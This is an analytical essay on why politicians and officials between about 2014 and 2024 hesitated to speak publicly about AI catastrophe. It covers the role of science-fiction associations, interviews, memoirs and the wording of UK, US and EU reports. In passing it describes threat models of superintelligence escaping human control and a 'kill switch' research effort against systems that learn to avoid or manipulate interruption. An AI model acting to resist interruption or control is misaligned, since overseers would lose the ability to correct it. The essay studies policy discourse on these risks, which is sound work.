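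Once they had taken up the issue, the campaigners handled the comparison with science fiction carefully. The first statement by any such organisation distanced itself from science fiction, conceding that some people might dismiss military robots as such. The campaign then put "killer robots" in its own name. Newspapers were using such language anyway, and Marc Garlasco, an experienced disarmament campaigner, thought that science fiction would be "the elephant in the room" if nobody mentioned it. He recommended bringing it up once and then moving on to the real world. The campaign's mascot was a friendly robot named David Wreckham, but campaigners talked to governments and military lawyers about "fully autonomous weapons" and "meaningful human control".

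Advocates of work on AI catastrophe have mostly tried to deny that the danger resembles science fiction. The journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast in March 2021 that films about robots that loathe humanity had "sort of damaged" work on the risk, because listeners found the idea ridiculous. skluug objects that a speaker who promises that the danger is nothing like *The Terminator*, and then describes machines exterminating humanity, will seem confused or evasive. skluug thinks the speaker should admit that it sounds crazy, with some humour, and carry on. Garlasco, whose side had a campaign in which to try this approach, gave similar advice.

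Delegates from 87 countries discussed autonomous weapons at a United Nations meeting in Geneva in May 2014. Carpenter, who attended, observed that no campaigner mentioned RoboCop or the Terminator in arguments on the floor. The people who brought up science fiction favoured the weapons and wanted to dismiss the campaigners' case as hype. One expert, Nils Melzer, opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be "objective" instead of "demonizing" the weapons, which Carpenter took as a jab at the campaign. In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, Carpenter also suggests that a silly comparison can calm a heated argument by letting both sides laugh.

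Carpenter concludes that the organisations' original fear of mockery was well founded, since critics did accuse them of scaremongering. But the accusations did not stop them, and within about a year and a half of the launch, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament had called for outlawing the weapons. The organisations may have overestimated the harm that mockery would do them. An official who stays silent about AI catastrophe could be making the same mistake and would never find out.

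### Whether fiction can move people to act

Philip Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues want the public to demand rules for AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) cites several films that they believe raised interest in an issue. All are documentaries, such as *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) on climate change and *Blackfish* (2013) on captive killer whales, except *The Day After* (1983), a drama about nuclear war. Yet they think films about AI have worked badly. These films give people a way to picture loss of control, but the heroes and killer robots make it seem to belong with "superhero villains" rather than policy.

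Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children mobilised people most, while warnings about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers do not think the risk is imaginary, so they had no obvious wish to find this, although they work for advocacy and communications organisations and have a strategy to recommend. Their test compared themes, so it cannot show why existential risk did badly. They propose that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Any of these could explain the result without films having played a part. The weak response also does not mean that people dismiss the danger, since the researchers report that around 60% of the public in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI.

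They also explain why *The Day After* could succeed where films about AI have not. Its audience had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many older viewers had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. skluug quotes the philosopher Toby Ord telling a similar story about asteroids. *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* (both 1998) drew wide attention, and political support for tracking asteroids grew at about the same time, but people had already seen news of a comet striking Jupiter. Ord counts this as a success, though Posner still complained about NASA's small asteroid budget a few years later.

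Both films dramatised something people could already point to, and officials worried about AI had no such event. *WarGames* was not based on a disaster either, but Vessey's report supplied the evidence a week later.

### Easy to picture and hard to take seriously

Lilla Vicsek and Robert Pinter, of Corvinus University in Budapest, interviewed 60 students from outside science and engineering for *Envisioning AI futures* (2026), half before ChatGPT's release and half after. They asked separately what the students could imagine and what they expected, which most research on films and AI does not do. Fifty students mentioned science fiction unprompted. Many pictured the Terminator when they tried to imagine a terrible future, and one felt influenced by the film without ever having seen it. The students found good futures much harder to describe.

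Most of the Budapest students thought the films greatly exaggerated a small truth, and they typically put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. Only six called science fiction entirely unrealistic, and two thought it highly realistic. A few had reacted against the gloom of the films and become more hopeful about AI. Vicsek and Pinter infer that people may dismiss real concerns because those concerns resemble film plots. That is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it by giving the students a serious warning to judge, and ministers may not react as the students did.

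The long delay the students expected could matter as much as ridicule. An official who thinks machines may one day escape control, but not for 150 years, can leave the subject out of a speech without hiding her views, dismissing the danger as fiction or fearing ridicule in the newspapers. Films may have helped persuade her that someone else will have to deal with the danger.

Fiction can make a danger vivid and also make those who warn of it look unserious, because people judge the danger and the speaker separately. If Kaplan's account is right, the film's plot worried Reagan enough that he questioned a general about it, but it also made his listeners try not to smile. A junior minister who told the same story in that room would have met the same amusement, and the general probably would not have reported back.

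Evidence that films spread worry therefore doesn't refute the claim that officials kept quiet for fear of sounding like science fiction. Some officials who censored themselves may even have got both their worry and their embarrassment from films. But if films tend to alarm officials, it is less likely that officials dismissed the risk because they associated it with films. The surveys and interviews don't show which explanation is right, because their respondents were members of the public, students and campaigners, who have much less to lose than officials by mentioning the Terminator.

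## What have officials said about their own reluctance?

The most useful testimony comes from anonymous interviews from before ChatGPT's release. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people whose jobs involved AI or biotechnology policy. Some were civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission. Others worked for companies or civil society groups.

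The interviews took place from late 2019 through 2020, so the interviewees could not know that the subject would later become respectable.

### Sixteen interviews

Nathan and Hyams, of the University of Warwick, found their first interviewees through trusted contacts and by approaching organisations directly, then found others through those interviewees, a method known as snowball sampling. This gave them access to very senior policymakers. But people tend to recommend colleagues who share their interests, and an official who thought catastrophe a silly subject had little reason to discuss it for up to 80 minutes. The sample probably includes too few people who dismissed such risks, although some interviewees did not work directly on catastrophic threats.

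The interviewers asked about each person's work, the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well governments were handling those dangers, what kept them from doing better, and what role the public should play. The topics did not include ridicule or science fiction, so anyone who brought up embarrassment probably did so without much prompting, which makes the remark more believable. Nobody seems to have asked the other interviewees about embarrassment, so they may have felt it too.

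Nathan and Hyams studied the transcripts using thematic analysis, in which researchers label passages with short codes, group related codes and look for patterns across the interviews. They identified four themes, which they called scepticism, realism, influence and governance outside of government.

The officials used "scepticism" to mean doubt that existing arrangements would work, not doubt that the dangers were real. One AI policymaker was unsure how the world would respond to a big international crisis involving AI. In late 2019, a senior government adviser feared that the world would take pandemics seriously only after one had happened, just as the United States had rethought its security only after the attacks of September 2001.

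The remarks under realism are about power and incentives. An epidemiologist who had advised several governments said that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because emergencies look like unpredictable one-off events. An intergovernmental civil servant said that international bodies have no incentive to look at risk, and that they respond to their mandates, the 24-hour news cycle and rival agencies that might get a bigger budget.

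"Influence" covers what individuals thought they could achieve, often by choosing the right words. Under "governance outside of government", interviewees placed their hopes in scientists, companies, investors and professional codes of conduct.

Remarks about how catastrophic risk sounds to other people belong to the theme of influence, and they make up a small part of it.

### Two people who worried about how it sounds

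One interviewee said talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders, and that policymakers who work on risk mitigation would think it "too far out". This interviewee thought "tail end risk mitigation" might fit better with ideas officials already use. Another, who had left the civil service for a non-governmental organisation, hoped that within three to five years they could tell a four-star general about working on existential risk and "not be looked at like I'm a doomsday prepper".

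These are only two people out of sixteen, and they describe somewhat different problems. A leader who is scared takes the danger at least partly seriously, unlike one who finds it too far out. An official might also soften a briefing to avoid alarming a minister, without any fear of looking foolish. Only the remark about the doomsday prepper is clearly about damage to reputation.

As Nathan and Hyams report them, neither remark mentions robots or films. A doomsday prepper is someone who stores food and weapons for the collapse of society, and a person who warned generals about engineered viruses could also expect to be seen as one. Since the study also covered biotechnology, the remarks are better evidence of a stigma around catastrophe in general than of one that *The Terminator* attached to AI. They fit Posner's idea that people find some hazards too weird to take seriously.

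Both speakers also kept working on the subject. Theoretical work had led the first to alert decision-makers to the dangers of AGI, and the second had built a career working on catastrophic risk. They changed their wording or wished that others would change their attitude. Officials who said nothing may have felt the stigma more strongly, but snowball sampling is most likely to miss them.

The former civil servant who mentioned doomsday preppers had felt the stigma personally, but attributed legislators' neglect of the long term to lack of time rather than stigma. This person said lawmakers are like "single parents with three jobs" and can think only about the next thing.

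Nathan and Hyams also give more weight to short-term incentives and crowded agendas. Their list of obstacles includes short-term incentives, economic and strategic competition between states, the language of policy, and the tendency of catastrophic risks to end up on the margins, but not ridicule. They think these risks often drop off the agenda almost by accident, because politicians are short of time and attention. They do conclude that words such as "risk assessment" and "foresight" are more likely to persuade policymakers than talk of global catastrophe, but they say their sample is too small to support general claims about policymaking.

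Officials also preferred problems they could act on. When interviewers asked a British research-policy official about threats from future technology, early in the Covid-19 crisis, the conversation soon turned to how government could build on what it had learned from the pandemic. A leading AI policymaker found it hard to have a meaningful conversation "in very general terms". Even a civil servant convinced by Bostrom's *Superintelligence* would still have struggled in 2020 to name a measure that a department could adopt within a year.

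Two other findings bear on how the silence might end. Several interviewees stressed the influence of speeches and articles by prominent policy figures, such as Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, who published an essay on AI in The Atlantic in 2018. Granovetter's model would predict this if one respected speaker can make it safer for many others to speak. One interviewee, who works to influence legislators, described persuading a senior aide to a member of Congress to take part of the subject seriously, then helping the aide change a few words in a directive. The change sent a significant amount of money to ethics research. According to the interviewee, the member neither cared about the issue nor understood it.

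In this case an aide allowed the subject to be raised instead of blocking it. The story also shows that officials can act on a catastrophic risk without anyone mentioning it in public, so a search of speeches would miss such cases.

### Clinton's staff and her regret

Clinton's remark about her staff comes from a passage about both automation and catastrophe. Manning reports in *Hillary Clinton Says She Should Have Addressed 'Rise of the Robots'* that conversations with Silicon Valley technologists had alarmed her. She feared that self-driving cars would displace millions of truckers and taxi drivers, and she cited estimates that automation could put a third of American men aged 25 to 54 out of work by 2050. She also discussed warnings that AI might one day threaten humanity's existence, and asked readers whether they had ever seen a film about machines that think for themselves "that ends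 well". She said her staff feared she would bring up the robots in Iowa, and added, "Maybe I should have."

Films seem to have sharpened her worry, or at least given her a way to express it, as *WarGames* did for Reagan. They did not stop her from taking the technologists seriously. By her account, the campaign around her held her back.

Clinton does not say what the staff were afraid of. They may have expected headlines about killer robots. But Iowa votes early in the presidential nomination contest, and campaign staff there would have worried about any long digression from wages and health care. "The rise of the robots" could also have meant job losses, which dominate Manning's account of the passage and are not a science fiction fear. Clinton does not name an aide or describe a speech that someone cut. "Lived in fear" is probably a joke at her own expense, although such jokes usually have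 some basis in fact.

The passage is therefore good evidence that her staff were anxious and that she came to regret her silence, but not that she would have made policy on AI catastrophe. Two months after the book came out, she told the radio host Hugh Hewitt that, if elected president, she had wanted a "blue ribbon commission" of leading experts to propose an American policy on AI. Brown's *Hillary Clinton Reveals How She Would Have Tackled the A.I. Era* reports that Clinton cited the alarm raised by Gates, Musk and Hawking. But her examples of what the commission would study were self-driving vehicles, lost jobs and the manipulation of personal data. Business Insider's *'Artificial intelligence is not our friend'* gives much the same examples from the interview. The commission might have discussed superintelligence, but she did not say that it would.

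Brown contrasts her plan with a remark by Steven Mnuchin, Donald Trump's treasury secretary. In March 2017 Mnuchin said that the loss of jobs to AI was "not even on our radar screen" and put it 50 to 100 years away. Like the students in Budapest, he thought the problem was distant. Job loss was the mildest danger on Clinton's list, and he dismissed it in public, apparently without embarrassment.

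### Private praise from Congress

Nate Soares has described something closer to self-censorship among politicians. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky. The book argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods will kill everyone.

In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, which Soares wrote a few months before the book came out, he recalls a dinner with an elected official. He had urged the other guests to say what they really thought about AI, and the boldest remark any of them made was that future systems might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that AI might improve itself, become superintelligent and wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little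 as three years.

In *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares retells what is evidently the same story and adds that the official was in office at the time. The two versions agree, but they come from one witness and describe one official.

The guests at that dinner, who were concerned about AI, held back and talked about a milder danger, while the official spoke bluntly in front of all of them. Soares does not report what the official had said in public, or why the official might have kept quiet there. If his account is accurate, at least one serving politician was extremely worried in private. The account provides little evidence about the years before 2023, because Soares says his conversations with officials began in the middle of that year.

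His account of the book's endorsements is more relevant to officials' public silence. Before publication, he and Yudkowsky asked many well-known people to endorse the book, and most of the elected officials they asked declined. Some praised it in private, but when Soares wrote, none of the members of Congress who had done so would endorse it publicly.

National security professionals were much more willing to give endorsements. Soares says he and Yudkowsky approached about seven, of whom five gave strong praise and one said there was no time. The seventh, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had set up the Pentagon's joint AI centre, doubted that the current path would lead to extinction but allowed that his doubt might be "a failure of imagination". Most of the endorsers Soares names had left government, including Fiona Hill, a former senior director on the National Security Council, and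 Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security.

People who knew government well but no longer answered to voters or a president were willing to sign, while people who still had to win elections were not. Fear of damaging their reputations would produce this pattern, but so could MIRI's choice of whom to approach, or chance, since seven is a small number. The former officials had also spent their careers on threats to national security, unlike a typical member of Congress.

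Politicians also have ordinary reasons to refuse an endorsement. An opponent could quote a book with this title in an advertisement. A member who thought there was a 5% chance of extinction from AI might be terrified and still not want to vouch for a book that treats extinction as almost certain. Some members may have read only a summary, or praised the book out of politeness. Soares himself mentions a whole group of media personalities who said they don't really endorse books, but many of them invited him and Yudkowsky onto their shows instead.

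At least one member of Congress has since recommended the book openly. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, held it up at a hearing. He had already been willing to discuss the subject publicly, having warned about machines more intelligent than people in a 2007 speech.

Soares is an advocate who wants people working on AI policy to talk plainly about extinction, and stories of officials who are more frightened than the campaigners help his case. He also asked his readers to preorder the book. He reports that some of his critics think the elected officials were telling their supporters what they wanted to hear. That would be easy at a private dinner with people who worry about AI, and the same doubt applies to what legislators tell any campaign group that briefs them, such as ControlAI. But Soares volunteers that most elected officials turned him down, which a purely promotional account would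 have left out. Because the politicians are anonymous, nobody else can ask them whether he understood them correctly.

Some people who write laws have softened their wording for tactical reasons. Soares advised friends who were helping to draft SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and the governor vetoed it in 2024. One of the drafters concluded that it had been slightly too controversial and that milder wording might have saved it. Soares thought politicians had mistaken it for regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies from newcomers, and that this was understandable because the bill required so little. He concedes that the episode supports both views about equally. The drafter later found the endorsements surprising, but pointed out that the success of blunt language in 2025 does not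 mean it would have worked in 2023.

### An Australian member of parliament and a British adviser

Andrew Leigh, a former economics professor who entered the Australian parliament in 2010, has spoken the most directly of any politician about his colleagues' attitudes. In 2021 he published *What's the Worst That Could Happen?*, a book on existential risk and populism. A few months later, the physicist Sean Carroll asked him on a podcast whether other politicians rolled their eyes at the subject. According to Carroll's published transcript, Leigh replied that politicians had come to accept pandemics and climate change as serious, but that many still regarded unchecked AI "as being in the realm of science fiction". Leigh himself considered it the most worrying catastrophic risk.

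This is the clearest statement from a serving legislator that people put AI catastrophe in the category of fiction. Leigh's comparison with other dangers makes it more useful, because a general lack of interest in the long term would have affected attitudes to climate change too. However, Covid-19 was still killing people when he spoke and Australia had recently had severe bushfires, so his colleagues could have seen both dangers on the news. They may have called AI science fiction because they lacked comparable evidence of danger from AI, not because they had refused to look.

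Leigh gave another reason in an interview that Global Geneva quotes, saying that existential risk as a whole gets little attention because politics "is often focused on the here and now". Both explanations could be true, since short-term thinking could make officials reluctant to address any remote danger, and AI's resemblance to fiction could make them more reluctant to address AI.

He also told Carroll that when he entered parliament, climate change was on his radar but AI was not. He said nothing about AI risk in 2010 because he had never considered it. He began to worry after thinking about the probabilities, including Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century.

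Leigh spoke publicly about AI risk once it worried him. In 2022, as a shadow assistant minister, he told Information Age that nobody should "benignly assume" that a superintelligence would share humanity's goals. Later, as an assistant minister in government, he gave a lecture on the economics of extinction and named rogue AI and engineered pandemics as the most likely causes. According to Country News, he said the danger was "not only" that a system might go rogue "in the science-fiction sense". He evidently still felt he had to address the comparison with science fiction.

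Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, reviewed Leigh's book in *Meeting the challenge of Global Extinction* (Australian Book Review, 2022). He writes that most politicians spend little time or emotional energy on whether human life will exist in a hundred years. Evans knew from his years in cabinet how ministers spend their time, but he is describing inattention to extinction in general, and he left parliament long before superintelligence became a public issue.

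James W. Phillips advised the British prime minister on science and technology. He was one of the "weirdos and misfits" whom Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser, had recruited. In *Mind games*, Phillips (2023) recalls that his team often talked to researchers at AI companies, some of whom were frightened. These researchers believed that superintelligence was much closer than anyone was saying in public, and they did not know how to control what they were building. Phillips and his colleagues grew increasingly concerned.

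He does not say that they kept this to themselves for fear of looking foolish. A few months earlier, in a conversation printed in The Spectator, he had said that concerns about AI "are often dismissed as eccentric" and that the technology is hard to explain because nobody fully understands it. Phillips and Yudkowsky (2023), in *‘We need to be terrified for our lives’*, also discuss how little people in government knew about the companies' aims. Phillips said that senior government science advisers did not seem to grasp what OpenAI was ultimately trying to build.

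Phillips comes closer than Leigh to describing damage to someone's reputation, because "eccentric" is a judgement about the person who raises the concern. But he does not say who dismissed such concerns or whether anyone went quiet as a result. He had less to fear than most officials, since Cummings had hired him partly for being unusual. The science advisers he mentions could hardly have suppressed a worry about superintelligence if they had not realised that companies were trying to create it.

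Mark Beall, who had worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, told a US House committee that the race towards superintelligence gets less attention than a more familiar kind of race because it is unprecedented and "harder to wrap our heads around" (Beall, 2025). If he is right, officials have no precedent to compare it with, only science fiction, which is an unhelpful comparison.

Officials whose job is to think about the future use fiction openly. The Royal Air Force has published stories by its own personnel about what the service might be like in 2040. Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, in the prime minister's office, employs several people who describe themselves as science fiction fans, and it has published imaginary artefacts from the future. Invented scenarios seem to cause little embarrassment when everyone treats them as an exercise, but an official who presents one as a forecast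 and asks the treasury for money because of it risks more embarrassment.

### How the testimony bears on each version of the claim

Two accounts suggest that officials censored themselves. A former civil servant dreaded seeming like a doomsday prepper, and Soares says that some politicians praised his book only in private. However, the civil servant was not talking specifically about AI, and Soares does not report the politicians' reasons. None of these people says that they worried about superintelligence, had a chance to speak about it, and kept quiet for fear of sounding like science fiction. Clinton comes closest, but she attributes the fear to her staff. Since 2023, such an admission would have made an official look far-sighted, so the scarcity of admissions is evidence against the idea that self-censorship was common. The evidence is weak, because few officials from those years have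 written memoirs and interviewers have seldom asked.

Leigh and Phillips provide the best evidence of dismissal by association, but both are describing other people. This may be unavoidable, because an official who dismissed the danger in a few seconds in 2016 probably does not remember doing so, and if she does, she will consider it sound judgement. First-hand testimony will therefore make this kind of dismissal look rarer than it was, while a worried official's account of colleagues may make it look more common than it was.

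The evidence for gatekeeping by staff comes almost entirely from one sentence by Clinton. The case of the congressional aide in Nathan and Hyams's study shows that staff can decide whether a subject reaches the text of a directive, but that aide helped to include it. Gatekeeping should be the easiest explanation to check, because an aide who cuts a paragraph knows that she did it and often has the earlier draft. Clinton's Iowa staff could say whether they were afraid of ridicule or only of wasting time.

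## How did government and committee reports word the danger?

Official reports have an advantage over later recollections such as Phillips's because nobody could revise them after AI catastrophe became a respectable subject. Between 2016 and 2024, British, American and European bodies published at least eight texts in which the danger might have come up. Most of those that mentioned it gave it only a few sentences.

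The passage may be that short because the writers found the subject embarrassing, because they considered the risk and judged it remote, or because their remit, the questions they had to answer, did not cover it. Embarrassed writers would tend to avoid the subject, joke about it, or cut it from a draft without giving a reason. Writers who had weighed the risk should give grounds for their judgment, such as a forecast or an expert's opinion. If the remit was the cause, other dangers outside it should be missing too.

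### The "Terminator" question

The UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee began an inquiry into robotics and AI in March 2016, after the government could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. The committee asked for submissions on jobs and skills, economic opportunities, research funding, and social, legal and ethical issues, the only category that could include loss of control.

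The danger came up at a hearing of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in May 2016. According to the committee's transcript, *Oral evidence* (2016), the chair, Nicola Blackwood, opened by citing Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". Jim Dowd, a Labour MP, then asked whether the public feared the creation of something "that we may not be able to control". Philip Nelson, the chair of Research Councils UK, answered that regulation would help, and that driverless cars in California were having fewer accidents than ordinary ones.

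Graham Stringer, another Labour MP, apologised before asking what he called "the 'Terminator' question". He wanted to know whether AI could get out of control as Skynet does, "even in the middle distance", and if not, why not.

Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, said it would be unwise to rule out great changes over a very long time, but he thought going too far down "the sci-fi route" would distract the MPs from jobs and growth. Nick Jennings, from the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, said such a thing would not trouble anyone in the room in their lifetime, because nobody knew how to get there from existing technology. Stringer pressed them twice more, and Nelson would not rule it out.

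The question then became a running joke. Matt Warman set aside "the Skynet problem" to ask about jobs, Dowd spoke of "the apocalyptic vision of Mr Stringer", and Blackwood ended the session by drawing everyone back from "the apocalyptic abyss".

Stringer evidently expected to look a little foolish, and his colleagues did tease him, but he asked the question, got an answer and followed it up. Dowd teased him while asking whether engineers could build in something like the laws in Isaac Asimov's stories, which forbid robots to harm people. So at least one of the people who teased him was interested in the same problem.

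The next panel included Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied existential risk. He told the MPs that in several surveys the average AI expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and a 10% chance of arriving in the 2020s. He acknowledged that people who choose to work on AI may be optimistic about it. The figures are hard to reconcile with Jennings's assurance, since a young MP in 2016 could expect to be alive in 2050.

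Blackwood asked Cotton-Barratt what legislators should do. He replied that it was too early for a definitive answer to many of the long-term questions and that legislators "should not be trying to create one". He said they should instead check that the rules they made for present systems would still work if AI became far more capable. A committee that followed this advice would have written very little about superintelligence, even if it had been alarmed.

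In *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), the MPs on the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee wrote very little about general AI, their term for AGI. The introduction has three sentences on it. The MPs wrote that nobody had developed it, that people disagreed about when or whether anyone would, and that Hawking and others thought it would be a mistake to dismiss highly intelligent machines as "mere science fiction". That warning comes from the 2014 article prompted by the film *Transcendence*. The MPs did not explain what the mistake could lead to, so readers don't learn what there is to fear. They also left Cotton-Barratt's survey dates out of the paragraph, although those were the least fanciful evidence they had on the subject.

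The MPs return to loss of control later, in engineering terms. Under the heading "Safety and Control", they discuss how to check that an AI system is working as intended. They mention that researchers at Google DeepMind and Oxford were developing a "kill switch" that would let people interrupt a system repeatedly without it learning to avoid or manipulate the interruption. Stringer had apologised for raising a larger version of this problem.

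Four organisations concerned with existential risk, including Cotton-Barratt's institute, had jointly suggested a commission like the one Mary Warnock led on the ethics of IVF in the 1980s. The MPs recommended a standing commission on AI to advise on matters including any regulation needed to limit the technology's progress. Such a commission could have studied superintelligence without the MPs having to mention it, much as the congressional aide in Nathan and Hyams's study changed a directive without public debate.

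When the MPs published the report on 12 October 2016, their acting chair, Tania Mathias, brought up films herself. Business Insider's *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn* quotes her saying that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled *Star Wars*, but that "science fiction is slowly becoming science fact". A politician who feared the comparison would have been unlikely to put it in a press statement. The four subjects in the call for evidence and the MPs' view that it was too soon for sector-wide regulations explain the brevity of their passage better than embarrassment does.

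### Extinction in a White House report

The White House published its own report on the same day, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In the covering letter, President Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, and chief technology officer, Megan Smith, wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to match or exceed broad human intelligence in the next 20 years.

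The council was blunter about the danger than the MPs had been. In a short passage on general AI, it described how machines might design ever better machines until people could no longer understand or control them, and it named human extinction as the worst outcome. It noted that this had long been a subject of science fiction and that influential figures in industry had recently voiced the same fear. It then concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy.

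Its main argument was that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near future whether or not the fears were justified. SSTI, an American organisation that follows innovation policy, quoted the council's advice to prepare for "longer-term speculative risks" by dealing with the security, privacy and safety problems already visible, and by paying for research on more advanced systems and how to manage them.

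Embarrassment doesn't explain this passage well. The council mentioned extinction, admitted that the fear resembled fiction, and supported its conclusion with a reason anyone could check. Some of the wording belittles the fear, but the argument would be just as strong without that wording.

Work on present-day security and privacy would help with a superintelligent system only if that system failed in ways similar to today's systems. A government that took the danger seriously might also want measures that no present problem would justify, such as talks with rival states about limits on the most capable systems. The council went some way towards this by recommending that the government monitor AI research worldwide for early warning of important changes.

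The forecast in the letter is also more confident than the surveys Cotton-Barratt cited. If the chance of human-level AI was 10% by the end of 2029 and 50% by 2045, a straight line between those points gives about 28% by the end of 2036, which few people would call very unlikely. The surveys were rough, and the council relied on private-sector experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Its members may well have been overconfident, but they had weighed the risk and stated their view of it.

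### "Far more mundane"

The House of Lords set up its Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in June 2017 "to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in artificial intelligence". This remit did not exclude extinction, which would be a social implication by any ordinary reading. The committee itself narrowed the subject in its report, *AI in the UK* (2018), by using "artificial intelligence" to mean narrow systems unless stated otherwise. It explained that these were likely to affect people most and that there had been "little to no progress" towards general AI, a judgement for which it cited a written submission by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge.

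The peers gave the subject one sentence in their summary, writing that they had discussed superintelligent machines but believed the real opportunities and risks to be "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature".

Superintelligence comes up again in a chapter on what the public understands about AI. The peers begin by saying that popular culture is "light-years away" from the reality, and that a non-specialist could be forgiven for picturing a humanoid robot, "with or without murderous intentions". Many AI researchers and others connected with AI development had told them that Hollywood and sensational journalism made the public too negative about AI, and drew attention to remote threats such as superintelligence at the expense of more immediate ones.

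The report discusses superintelligence outside its chapter on mitigating the risks of AI, whose headings are legal liability, criminal misuse and autonomous weapons. The peers treated superintelligence more as a misunderstanding to correct than as a risk to assess. Of all the official texts from before 2023, this one comes closest to dismissing the danger because of its association with science fiction, since it describes the danger mainly as something people believe in after watching films.

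The witnesses also had their own interests. Some feared that the public would turn against AI as it had against genetically modified crops, which would have been bad for their work. But the peers also recorded the opposite complaint, that researchers had exaggerated what AI could do to win grants, and concluded that the government should not try to promote an entirely positive view of AI. They knew that many computer scientists preferred the term "machine learning", partly because it was less likely to mislead the public. But they were not especially nervous about the associations of "artificial intelligence", and chose to use it despite what they called its "difficult baggage".

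When the Lords debated the report that November, the committee's chairman, Tim Clement-Jones, said his committee had worked against a background of "lurid forecasts of doom and destruction" on one side and blind optimism on the other (Hansard, 2018). He said the committee was "certainly not of the school of Elon Musk" and that the evidence had led its members to believe the risks of AI were avoidable or could be reduced.

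This is one of the few first-hand explanations for the tone of an official text, and it attributes that tone to evidence. But Clement-Jones did not describe the case for taking superintelligence seriously or say what was wrong with it. Taking a position between Musk and the optimists is also a good way to sound sensible. He mentioned "a fair few lively meetings" at which members decided what to make of it all. Anyone who attended could say whether the members argued about superintelligence or merely laughed at it.

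### Two European texts and their drafts

Earlier drafts of two European texts survive, so readers can see what the writers took out. In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a socialist member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, drafted a resolution on legal rules for robots. The Parliament adopted an amended version in February 2017. A group of 52 experts appointed by the European Commission published draft ethics guidelines for AI in December 2018 and the final version in April 2019.

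| Passage | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament: opening | Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and Karel Čapek's robots show that people have long dreamed of intelligent machines | Kept |
| Parliament: AI that surpasses people | It could come within a few decades and, without preparation, threaten humanity's control over its creation and perhaps the survival of the species | It could come in the long term; no consequences given |
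| Parliament: Asimov's laws | They apply to the designers of robots until robots become self-aware, if they ever do | They apply to designers; no mention of self-awareness |
| Commission's experts: longer-term concerns | Artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and self-improving AGI appear in the main text, as very improbable but potentially very harmful | The examples move to a footnote, which adds that many people think them unrealistic; the main text calls for regular reassessment |

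Delvaux had written that AI might endanger the human species. Her colleagues in the Parliament removed that warning, kept only the possibility that AI could surpass human intellect, and changed "a few decades" to "the long term". At first, these amendments look like good evidence of embarrassment.

The members removed the serious forecast but kept the opening, with its references to Frankenstein and other literature. If they had wanted to avoid sounding like science fiction, the opening would have been the easiest thing to cut, since it contains no policy and invites the jokes they would have feared. Someone who thought the forecast was wrong, or that it didn't belong in a text on liability and insurance, would have made the same changes.

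Embarrassment could still explain the change if members minded endorsing a science fiction story but not mentioning one. Nobody takes a mention of Frankenstein in a preamble for a forecast, just as nobody takes the Royal Air Force's stories about 2040 for one, but a legislator who votes for a sentence about the survival of the species is endorsing it. This explanation is plausible, but comparing the two versions of the text cannot confirm it, because the adopted resolution gives no reason for the change.

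The same members of the Parliament also cut Delvaux's request that governments consider a general basic income in case robots destroyed many jobs, which no one would associate with films. She publicly blamed conservative and liberal groups for refusing to face the possible effects on employment. Members were evidently willing to remove speculative or costly warnings that didn't sound like science fiction. They also kept some provisions relevant to loss of control, such as advice to designers to include kill switches.

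The Commission's experts noted in their draft guidelines that the section on critical concerns, including longer-term ones, had been highly controversial among them, and they asked the public for comments. In the final guidelines, they shortened the discussion and moved AGI and superintelligence into a footnote. But they also added a call for regular assessment of these concerns, because the possible effects were so large and the prospects so uncertain.

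A committee that cannot agree usually produces a footnote saying that some believe a claim and many others do not. One member, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, described part of the bargaining in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019. He had helped draw up a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit. In principle, these included systems that people could no longer understand and control. According to Metzinger, industry representatives and members who wanted a "positive vision" insisted on removing the phrase "red lines", and the group wrote of "critical concerns" instead.

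Metzinger was a disappointed participant, and other members might describe the events differently. But if colleagues had called his ideas science fiction, he would have had every reason to say so, and he complained instead that commercial interests had weakened the text. Commercial influence would have softened the wording on social scoring and autonomous weapons as much as the wording on superintelligence.

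### An inquiry into extreme risks

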